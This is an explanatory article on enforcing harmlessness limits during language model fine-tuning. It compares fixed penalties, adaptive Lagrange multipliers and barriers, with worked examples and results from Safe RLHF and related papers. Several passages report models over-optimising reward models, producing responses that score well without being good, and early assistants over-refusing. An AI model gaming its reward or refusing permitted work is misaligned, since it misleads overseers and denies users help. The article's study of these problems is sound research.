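# Penalty, Lagrangian and Barrier Methods for Harmlessness Constraints in Language Model Fine-Tuning

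## The constrained fine-tuning problem

Constrained fine-tuning trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its measured harmfulness below a preset limit. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that turned text-predicting models into chat assistants. Developers have three main ways to enforce the limit: a penalty with a fixed weight, a penalty whose weight rises and falls during training (a Lagrange multiplier), and a barrier that penalizes the model more heavily as it nears the limit. Researchers disagree about which works best, but they mostly define the problem the same way, apart from notation.

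### How RLHF works

A model trained only to predict internet text does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a 405-billion-parameter model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produces the right name, then continues with text about governors, treaties and the calendar.

RLHF corrects this in three steps. Developers first train the model on example questions and answers. Next, people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by scoring each response. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems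 with checkable answers.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a 3-point lead means about 95%. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. This is a problem when deciding whether a response is harmful, rather than just more harmful than another.

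The scores also only approximate human judgement, and long training against them produces responses that score well without being good. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic measured this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimised language models against one reward model and checked the results with the other. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores.

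The standard protection is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from the reference model, the model as it was before this stage of fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new model and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior becomes more different. RLHF multiplies the divergence by a weight β and subtracts the result from the reward.

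### Why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Harmlessness is a problem for this scheme because refusing is easy. Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with text tasks and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. A reward model that learned mainly helpfulness or mainly harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other quality. Many of the project's early assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this is to be expected, because a bare "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on harmful prompts, and recognising such prompts takes less skill than being useful.

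The obvious fix is to train one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, and it partly works. Bai and colleagues used this approach to train assistants that were very helpful and much less harmful, and their larger reward models handled the mixture better than the smaller ones. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) examined what is lost when the two are combined. They trained 54 reward models, a third on helpfulness data, a third on harmlessness data and a third on both. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes dangerous requests with innocent ones that merely sound dangerous, the harmlessness-only models judged correctly 99% of the time when the right response was a refusal, but only 6% of the time when it was an answer.

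Of the cases that at least one specialist scored correctly, the mixed models got only 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. All 54 models were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and given the trend with size that Bai and colleagues saw, these figures probably overstate the conflict inside a large reward model. But a larger reward model must still weigh the two goals against each other, and with a single score, developers cannot see that weighting or change it without new data.

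### Separate reward and cost models

The alternative is to collect the two judgements separately and combine them only during training. In *Safe RLHF*, the source of the constrained formulation, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The annotators also labelled every response safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. For one of the prompts, "How to become a serial killer", a complete, well-organised answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness, so no annotator has to decide which matters more.

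Agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single combined ranking. The gap is modest, but spot checks also favored separate labels. In those checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and less than 80% of the combined ones.

These labels are used to train a reward model and a cost model. The reward model is trained on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model is trained on the harmlessness rankings, with more harmful responses scoring higher, and on the safe and unsafe labels, which push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Zero therefore marks a boundary between safe and unsafe responses, which an ordinary reward model lacks, and this makes a numerical limit on cost meaningful. The cost model also makes errors, which matter most when scores are close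 to the limit.

### The problem and its notation

Write x for a prompt, y for a response, r(x, y) for the reward and c(x, y) for the cost. Let π be the model in training and π₀ the reference model, and let E[·] be the average over prompts and over π's own responses. The problem is then:

maximise J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in this form, with τ in place of d. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a limit on expected cost as the standard objective of constrained RLHF.

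The expected cost is E[c], and the threshold is d. The margin, m = d − E[c], is positive when the expected cost is below the threshold, zero at the boundary and negative when the expected cost is above the threshold. The models with m ≥ 0 form the safe region, or feasible region, in the space of models. A model in this region can still write harmful responses, because the constraint limits only the expected cost.

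Papers use different sign conventions, so the same formula can have opposite meanings in different papers. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores harmlessness instead of harm, so its constraint keeps the average score above a floor. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) does the same by flipping the sign of Safe RLHF's cost model. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sets minimum rewards, then rewrites them as quantities that must not exceed zero.

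The sign convention in Safe RLHF is the easiest to misread. Safe RLHF adds d to the expected cost and requires the sum to be at most zero, so the threshold as defined here is −d. In the second and third of its three training rounds, d is 3, so the threshold is −3, which is stricter than zero.

### A limit on the average or on every response

The constraint above limits only the average cost, so a model can satisfy it and still produce harmful responses. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two responses with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which is under a limit of zero, although the second response is harmful. In a training experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already under the limit while nearly half of its responses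 were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

Requiring c(x, y) ≤ d for every prompt and every response the model might give would rule this out. Any model that meets this constraint also meets the average constraint, but the reverse does not hold. Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal in this stricter form, then relaxed it to the average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee something about all possible responses. There are far too many to search, as Peng and colleagues point out, and the cost function has no explicit form to guide the search. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) add in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that such training would have to target the worst violation, which makes it brittle.

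The strict constraint is also impossible for a standard language model to satisfy exactly, because the model gives every sequence of words, including harmful ones, at least a tiny probability. A constraint on the average cost is much easier to work with, because training already estimates the average reward from a batch of sampled responses and can estimate the average cost from the same batch.

Some formulations fall in between. A chance constraint caps the probability of a harmful response. Dhillon and colleagues show that this is an average constraint, because the probability equals the average score when harmful responses score 1 and all others score 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the limit on expected cost but requires a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026)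 constrains the distribution of costs so that the trained model puts less probability on high-cost responses than the reference model did. Most papers constrain only the average cost.

### The multiplier as a price

Tightening the limit d usually makes the model less helpful, and the Lagrange multiplier λ measures by how much. At the exact solution for a given d, raising d by a tiny amount raises the best achievable J by λ times that amount, and lowering d reduces J at the same rate. Chittepu and colleagues call λ, which is measured in reward per unit of cost, a "shadow price for harmfulness".

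With the right multiplier λ, the model that maximises the unconstrained objective J(π) − λ · E[c] also solves the constrained problem. This holds if at least one model satisfies the constraint with margin to spare (Slater's condition) and the optimisation ranges over all possible probability distributions. A neural network can represent only some of these distributions, and its training problem is not concave, so the result is a useful guide in practice but is not guaranteed to hold.

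If the model that maximises J without the constraint already has an expected cost below d, the limit does not bind. A small change in d then has no effect, so λ is zero. Conversely, if λ is positive, the optimum lies exactly on the boundary. At the optimum, therefore, at least one of λ and m is zero, which can be written as λ · m = 0. This condition is called complementary slackness.

### A two-answer example

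Li and colleagues built a toy problem that is small enough to solve by hand. It has one prompt and two possible answers. With their signs converted to costs, the numbers are these:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Probability under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

The KL weight β is 0.05 and the threshold d is 0. Let p be the probability that the model gives answer A. The expected reward is then p, and the expected cost is 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.3. The margin is 0.3 − p, so the constraint is p ≤ 0.3.

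To find the optimum, look at how J changes with p:

dJ/dp = 1 − β · ln[ (p / (1 − p)) / (0.3 / 0.7) ]

The 1 is the gain in reward and the rest is the KL penalty, which is weak because β is so small. The slope stays positive until p is so close to 1 that answer B has a probability of about five in a billion, so without a constraint the model would almost always give answer A. With the constraint, the best choice is the largest p allowed, p = 0.3.

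That is the reference model, where the two odds in the formula are equal, so the logarithm is zero and the slope of J is 1. The expected cost also rises by 1 for each unit of p, so the slope of J − λ · E[c] is 1 − λ. This slope must be zero at the optimum, so λ = 1.

The example confirms the interpretation of the multiplier as a price. Raising d to 0.01 moves the optimum to p = 0.31, which increases the reward by 0.01 and the KL penalty by only about 0.00001. At d = 0.8, the limit no longer binds and the multiplier is zero, because even a model that always gives answer A has an expected cost of only 0.7.

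For any other fixed λ, the model that maximises J − λ · E[c] satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.3 / 0.7) + (1 − λ) / β

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.9 raises p, the probability that the model gives answer A, from 0.3 to 0.76, and raising λ to 1.1 lowers it to 0.05.

The optimal model gives the harmful answer 30% of the time, so it is not harmless in the everyday sense. It meets the constraint because the negative cost of answer B offsets the cost of the harmful answer. A limit on every response would force p to zero. Training starts from the optimal model, so any movement away from p = 0.3 comes from the method and not from the problem.

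### Three ways to enforce the limit

Each method trains the model on reward minus some weight times cost. What differs is where the weight comes from.

With a fixed penalty, the developers choose a weight w before training and leave it alone:

maximise J(π) − w · E[c(x, y)]

Pandit and colleagues use a rectified penalty, which replaces the expected cost with max(0, E[c] − d). This penalty is zero while the constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation.

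The Lagrangian method searches for the price during training:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of J(π) + λ · m

In practice, training alternates between improving the model a little at the current λ and updating λ, which is raised if the margin is negative and lowered if it is positive, but never below zero. Dai and colleagues depart slightly from the formula in their implementation by splitting the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost. This gives the penalty a weight of β(1 + λ)/2 relative to the reward, so the pull towards the reference model strengthens as λ increases.

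The barrier method adds the logarithm of the margin, with a weight μ:

maximise J(π) + μ · log(m)

As the margin shrinks to zero, this term falls without limit. It acts on the model like a weight of μ/m on the cost, which is small deep inside the safe region and very large near the boundary. The logarithm is defined only for a positive margin, so training has to start inside the safe region. Chen and colleagues assume that the developers have such a starting model. The reference model in the two-answer example would not qualify because its margin is exactly zero. Dhillon and colleagues avoid the requirement with a relaxed log barrier, which continues the curve as a straight line once the margin drops below a small value s. The weight on cost then stays at μ/s however unsafe the model is.

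## The case for a multiplier that adjusts during training

In the two-answer example, setting the cost weight only 10% away from the right value moved the model far from the optimum. The example's very small KL weight exaggerates the problem, but developers who choose the cost weight themselves also have to guess it in real training. With the Lagrangian method, they set the cost limit and training finds the weight. Li and colleagues call this a standard approach to constrained RLHF. The best-known version is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at ICLR in 2024.

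### One training step in Safe RLHF

The model starts each step by writing two responses to each prompt in a batch. The reward model and the cost model each score the finished responses.

The PPO (proximal policy optimisation) algorithm then updates the model. A separate network, the critic, predicts the score from the text so far, and the advantage is roughly the actual score minus the prediction. PPO makes tokens (words or pieces of words) with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also limits the size of each change. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (10% in Safe RLHF), moving it further in the same direction brings no benefit.

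Safe RLHF computes one advantage for reward, A_R, and another for cost, A_C. Leaving aside the details of the limit on changes, the update follows

(A_R − λ · A_C) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing as λ grows. Reward and cost have equal weight at λ = 1, while cost has 80% of the weight at λ = 4.

The last part of the step changes λ. Safe RLHF keeps a moving average of the cost model's scores, written C̄ here, and compares it with the threshold d:

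ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · (C̄ − d)

The step size α sets how fast λ reacts. Because the rule updates ln λ, λ can approach zero but always stays positive. The extra λ on the right, which comes from taking the gradient with respect to ln λ, makes large multipliers move faster than small ones. With α = 0.01 and an average cost 2 points above the threshold, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.02, or from 5 to 5.53. If the cost stayed at that level, λ would take about 25 updates to double from 1 to 2 and about 13 more to reach 4. With the cost 2 points below the threshold, λ would take about 50 updates to fall from 1 to 0.5, so the rule reacts faster to a violation than to an equally large safety margin.

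Dai and colleagues changed the settings between their three rounds of training:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold d | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on imitating the original training examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The last row is for a separate term that encourages the model to keep reproducing the example answers it learned from before RLHF. A public copy of the training script from PKU-Alignment, the team behind Safe RLHF, uses a larger step size of 0.1, averages cost over a window of 128 responses, and caps λ at 5. The paper's list of settings doesn't include a cap.

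### The argument for it

Advocates argue that a fixed weight is hard to choose. The right value depends on the scales of the reward model and the cost model, on the prompts and on the model in training. If developers retrained the cost model and its scores came out twice as large, the correct weight would halve. They would have to find the new value by trial runs, whereas a threshold of zero would still separate safe responses from unsafe ones. *SafeDojo* (2026), which applies a multiplier to models that control robots, likewise objects that a fixed weight makes the trade-off between reward and cost sensitive to a number picked by hand.

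A limit is also easier to interpret than a weight. Nobody outside the project can tell what a weight of 2 implies for users, but a limit that caps the rate of violations is a plain statement about behaviour. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) sets its limits this way. Safe RLHF only partly has this advantage. Its threshold of zero has a natural meaning, but the threshold of −3 used in later rounds is in the cost model's own units and corresponds to no particular rate of harm.

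The third advantage is that the multiplier shrinks once the average cost is below the threshold, so training goes back to improving helpfulness. A fixed penalty puts the same weight on reducing cost however safe the model already is. Dai and colleagues give this difference as the reason that none of the seven fixed weights they tested balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as Safe RLHF.

The method still involves some guesswork, because developers must choose a threshold, a starting λ and a step size. Dai and colleagues changed all three after the first round. In theory, the starting value and step size affect only how quickly λ reaches the right weight. But fine-tuning runs are short, so training may stop before λ gets there.

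### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompts. In each of three rounds, they collected new responses, had crowdworkers label them, trained a new reward model and a new cost model, and then ran the constrained training. They named the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

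Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Beaver-v3 was also more helpful. Dai and colleagues measured both qualities with Elo ratings, which turn the results of pairwise comparisons into a single scale. Based on human judgments, Beaver-v3 was rated 363.86 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, Beaver-v3 would therefore beat Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% of the time on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

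The order of the gains is consistent with the case for an adjusting multiplier. Harmful content declined in the first two rounds. In the third, when the model was already fairly safe, its responses mainly gained reward, and most stayed harmless. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier.

How much of the total improvement came from the multiplier is hard to tell, because so much else changed. Each round used new human labels on the current model's responses, and new scorers. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and added the successful ones to the training prompts. Dai and colleagues say this made the models more harmless. A tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks went into the evaluation set, so the later models were tested on prompts much like some of their training prompts. The weight on imitating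 the original examples fell from 8 to 1, which gave the model more freedom to change and may have made it more helpful. Dai and colleagues did not repeat the three rounds with the same data and a fixed weight in place of the adjusting multiplier.

Dai and colleagues also had annotators give a single overall preference for each pair of first-round responses, then trained a model on those preferences by conventional RLHF. The model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Because the labels, the scorers and the training method all changed together, the result supports Safe RLHF as a whole and not the multiplier in particular. The sweep of fixed weights comes closest to isolating the multiplier.

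The results are also dated. Alpaca-7B derives from the first LLaMA model and gave harmful responses about half the time. The experiment shows that an adaptive multiplier can correct a large constraint violation, but developers today usually start from models with much smaller violations.

### Multipliers as protection against over-optimisation

Around the same time, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used learned multipliers for a different purpose. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, they wanted to stop models from pushing a reward model's score past the point where it still tracks quality. This is harder when developers combine several reward models, because each one stops being useful at a different score, and that score depends on the other reward models.

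They ran a small test in which GPT-2, an early language model, wrote the next line of everyday conversations. One scorer measured how closely the line's wording matched what the person in the original conversation had said. The other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking or informing. The researchers used the average of several other automatic measures as their standard of true quality. As training raised either score, true quality first rose and then fell. They called the score at which quality peaked the proxy point, and used the proxy points as limits.

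The constrained problem is to keep the model as close as possible to the original while each score reaches its proxy point. Each scorer has a multiplier that rises while its score is below the proxy point and falls when the score is above it. In one version, ξ-PPO, a multiplier can also become negative, which pushes an overshooting score back down.

Across five random seeds, ξ-PPO and a variant without negative multipliers both beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, since Moskovitz and colleagues chose the fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. When they trained three times as long, ξ-PPO also maintained its performance better than PPO, whose weights suited only the original length of training. Setting the limits 10% too high or too low made the results worse.

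This adds to the case for Safe RLHF, because easing off once a score is good enough preserves helpfulness and also weakens the training pressure to exploit the scorer's mistakes. But the benefit depended on knowing where to stop, which required access to the true measure of quality. A search that adjusted the limits during a single run could replace the ten preliminary runs, though it still had to query the true measure. Learned multipliers did not guarantee good results either. Another variant, which maximised the combined scores while capping each of them, did worse than the other two constrained methods, probably because its updates were less stable.

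Moskovitz and colleagues also needed several practical fixes. They kept the multipliers within a fixed range and updated them with little momentum, because with more momentum a multiplier stayed high too long after the model had met its constraint. They judged violations by the scores the model received rather than by the critic's predictions, which were too inaccurate early on to show whether the constraint held.

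### Newer algorithms

Researchers have since used an adaptive multiplier with algorithms other than PPO, including DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) started from a model trained with a fixed λ of 2 and then let λ adapt for 20 steps, which took less than an hour. λ rose while the cost was above the limit and fell once the cost dropped below it. Looser limits gave more helpful and less harmless models, as expected, although both qualities were scored by the Safe RLHF team's reward and cost models rather than by people.

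Most of the recent work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs no critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from its score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a safety version that alternates GRPO steps with updates to the multipliers.

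Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the multiplier. Suppose a scorer gives the probability p that a response helps with a harmful request, and the reward is 1 − p. Subtracting the penalty λp leaves 1 − (1 + λ)p. Raising λ from 0 to 4 makes the differences between responses five times as large, but it also makes the standard deviation five times as large. The advantages therefore stay the same however large λ becomes, and raising it does not affect the model.

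Girgis and colleagues analysed the more general case, in which reward and cost measure different things. There the multiplier does have an effect, but changing one multiplier also changes the relative weight of the reward and of every other constraint. To correct this, they standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them using the multipliers. This kept models closer to their limits in a grid-based game, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, none of which involved harmful responses.

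### A recent test on harmful requests

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, provides the best-documented application to harmlessness. Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text, under two limits: it should help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of benign ones. Each limit has its own multiplier, and the update rule is simpler than in Safe RLHF:

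λ_new = λ_old + 0.5 · (estimated rate − limit), kept between 0 and 10

If the estimated rate of harmful help is 20%, λ rises by 0.05 per step. Unlike the Safe RLHF rule, this rule can reduce λ to zero.

The scorer was an existing 4-billion-parameter language model with no special training for the task. It ranked responses well, but it greatly overestimated refusals, reporting an average refusal probability of 0.18 on benign prompts where the labelled rate was 0.02. The limit on refusals therefore looked violated when it was not, and its multiplier rose and pushed the model to refuse less. Han corrected the scores that the multipliers act on, using a few hundred labelled responses. These are the averages over three random seeds, with reward and cost standardised separately as Girgis and colleagues propose:

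| Training | Harmful responses to 1,037 adversarial prompts | Refusals of 100 benign but risky-looking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Multipliers, uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Multipliers, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

With corrected scores, harm was lower than under plain GRPO in every seed. On HADES, a separate benchmark that hides harmful intent in images, harm fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. This came with some extra refusals, although these stayed well below the 10% limit. When Han used GRPO's ordinary standardisation instead, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm was no lower than without limits (10.2%).

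A separate language model judged the responses and also supplied the labels for the correction, which could have favoured the corrected runs. Two checks make this less worrying. In a related set-up, a correction based on a different model's labels gave nearly the same result (6.6% harm, compared with 6.1%), and a human annotator who labelled 200 responses mostly agreed with the judge.

Han also tested the advocates' claims about the weight directly, with a different scorer and a single seed. Under a loose limit of 20%, the harm multiplier peaked at 0.98 and was back at zero by step 53 of 80. The model ended up about as harmful as one trained without a limit, as it should if that model already met the limit. Limits of 10% and 5% brought harm down to 7.6% and 6.5%. In the 5% run, the multiplier was still rising at the last step, so training ended before it had settled.

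In the 10% run, the multiplier rose to 2 and then fell to about 1.4. Han trained two more models with the weight fixed at these values. A fixed weight of 2 did about as well as the multiplier, with 8.1% harm. A fixed weight of 1.42 left harm at 12.0%, no better than no penalty. So a fixed weight can match a multiplier, but the developers would have needed the adaptive run to find that weight, and the run's final value would have been too low. The difference between the two fixed weights may be partly due to chance, since the benefit of the 10% limit itself ranged from 0.2 to 5.7 percentage points across three seeds.

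The weight of 2 did not work as well with the first scorer, where it gave 9.7% harm, compared with 7.1% for multipliers with corrected scores. Multipliers with uncorrected scores did worse than either, at 12.7%, so an adaptive weight is better than a guess only if the scorer's estimate of the rate is roughly right. Correction also mattered for a larger, 8-billion-parameter model that already met the limits. The multipliers correctly stayed inactive when the scores were corrected, but raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7% without the correction.

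## The case for finding the multiplier separately from the policy update

In Han's run with a 5% limit on harmful help, the multiplier λ was still rising when training ended. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, argue that developers don't need to search for λ during training. They accept the Lagrangian formulation but object to adjusting λ after every small change to the model, which they say takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. The KL penalty lets developers calculate λ beforehand from the reference model's responses, then train the model once with λ fixed.

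### The best model for a fixed λ

With λ fixed, the task is to maximise E[r − λc] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). The solution has an exact formula:

π_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β) / Z_λ(x)

The factor Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, take logarithms and rearrange:

r − λc = β · ln(π_λ / π₀) + β · ln Z_λ

Substituting this into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into

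β · ln Z_λ(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term is the same for every model π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the unique maximizer.

The best model is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. With β = 0.1, if one response's r − λc is one point higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies its probability relative to the other by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Z_λ sums over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly for a real language model, and developers still have to train a network to approximate π_λ.

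### A convex problem in λ alone

Because the best model for each λ is known, it can be substituted back into the Lagrangian. What remains is the dual function, which depends only on λ:

g(λ) = β · E_x[ ln E_{y∼π₀}[ exp((r − λc) / β) ] ] + λ · d

Here E_x is the average over prompts, and the inner average is over the reference model's responses. For any λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is at least as large as the best J that a safe model can achieve. Under Slater's condition, the lowest value of g equals that best J, so the right multiplier is the λ that minimises g.

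Chittepu and colleagues derive the slope and curvature:

g′(λ) = d − E_{π_λ}[c]

g″(λ) = (1/β) · E_x[ Var_{π_λ}(c) ]

The slope of g at λ is the margin that π_λ would have. The curvature is a variance divided by β, so it is never negative and g is convex. Raising λ therefore never raises the expected cost of π_λ, and a binary search can find the multiplier by moving to higher values when the margin is negative and lower values when it is positive. If the margin is already positive or zero at λ = 0, the multiplier is zero.

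In the two-answer example, the dual function is

g(λ) = 0.05 · ln[ 0.3 · exp((1 − 0.7λ) / 0.05) + 0.7 · exp(0.3λ / 0.05) ]

| λ | g(λ) | Probability of answer A under π_λ | Slope (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | almost 1 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | almost 0 | 0.3 |

A binary search between 0 and 4 first tries 2, finds a positive margin, then tries 1 and stops. The minimum of g is 0.3, which equals the best J, an expected reward of 0.3 with no KL penalty.

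### One-shot dualization, step by step

Huang and colleagues require the trained model's expected cost to be at least b points below the reference model's, which is equivalent to setting the limit d to the reference model's expected cost minus b. This helps with cost models trained only on comparisons. Their scores can shift by an arbitrary amount from one prompt to the next, but the shift cancels when one model's cost is subtracted from the other's.

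Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sample responses from the reference model and score each one with the reward and cost models. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each.
2. For a trial value of λ, weight each response by exp((r − λc) / β), rescale the weights for each prompt to add up to 1, and calculate the weighted average cost. This estimates the expected cost of π_λ without training it.
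3. Adjust λ until the estimate meets the limit. If the developers later want a different limit or a different β, they can reuse the same scores.
4. Train the model to maximise r − λc, with the usual KL penalty and λ fixed.

The last step is ordinary RLHF with a modified reward. Huang and colleagues do it with DPO, which also relies on the closed-form policy. Setting λ to zero and rearranging the formula gives r = β · ln(π / π₀) + β · ln Z. A model's probabilities therefore imply a reward for each response, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts the implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model to make the recorded human choices as likely as possible. DPO doesn't need a critic or have to generate new responses during training.

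Human choices about helpfulness don't reflect r − λc, so Huang and colleagues generate artificial ones. For each pair of responses, they sample the winner with the Bradley–Terry probability for the difference in r − λc. They also offer a version for developers without reward and cost models. It trains one model on helpfulness choices and another on harmlessness choices, then uses the two models' implied rewards as the scores. This version did slightly worse, which they attribute mainly to inaccurate implied rewards.

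The estimate of λ settled with about 600 prompts, but it was more sensitive to the number of responses per prompt. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, λ came out too high, especially for strict limits. This is probably because reweighting can't bring the average cost below that of the safest sampled responses, so a small sample makes low costs look harder to reach.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the samples grow, but their bound is too loose for developers to work out how large the samples need to be. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ no higher than 1, and β = 0.1, the bound contains a factor above 10³⁴, divided only by the square root of the number of responses per prompt.

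### Predicted and measured costs

Huang and colleagues tested whether the calculated λ produces the intended cost after training. They started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, used the Safe RLHF team's reward and cost models, and set β to 0.1. They chose eight values for the required improvement, calculated λ for each, and trained a separate model with each λ. Then they scored two responses per prompt on a held-out test set:

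| λ | Predicted reduction in cost | Measured reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fell within the measured interval. In the other two, at λ = 0.50 and λ = 0.90, the trained model was slightly safer than predicted. This is the best evidence for the approach, particularly since the models were trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. But the same cost model supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so the test can't show whether people would find the responses safer. When GPT-4 Turbo compared responses instead, the one-shot models were safer at any given level of helpfulness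 than the other models tested, including Beaver-v1.

Each model took about 15 hours on a single A6000 graphics processor. Huang and colleagues estimate that Safe RLHF would take 40 to 60 hours, extrapolating from another team's experiment.

### Other ways to choose λ with DPO

In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) still search for λ during training, but they change it only after a complete DPO run. For each value, they relabel the preference data according to r − λc, train the model and measure its average cost. Unlike the one-shot method, their method uses the trained model's cost to choose the next λ.

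Their experiment used Llama-2-7B and a cost limit of zero. They sampled five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 |

With λ = 0.4, the model finished just under the limit and kept more than two thirds of the reward that DPO achieved without a limit. With λ = 1, it was safer than the constraint required and had a lower reward as a result. The comparison with Beaver-v1 is less informative, because Beaver-v1 started from a different model and ended at a lower cost. The costs of individual responses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.70 at λ = 0.4, which means many were still well above zero.

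Stepwise alignment (SACPO), which Wachi and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the reward first and the cost second. This is possible because the factor exp((r − λc) / β) in the closed-form policy equals exp(r / β) · exp(−λc / β). Developers run DPO on helpfulness choices, then run it again on harmlessness choices, with the first result as the new reference model and β/λ as the KL weight. They don't need a separate reward or cost model, but they must supply λ. Du, Kong and Srikant object in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that SACPO's theoretical guarantee depends on how far the chosen λ is from the right one, a distance the method does not limit.

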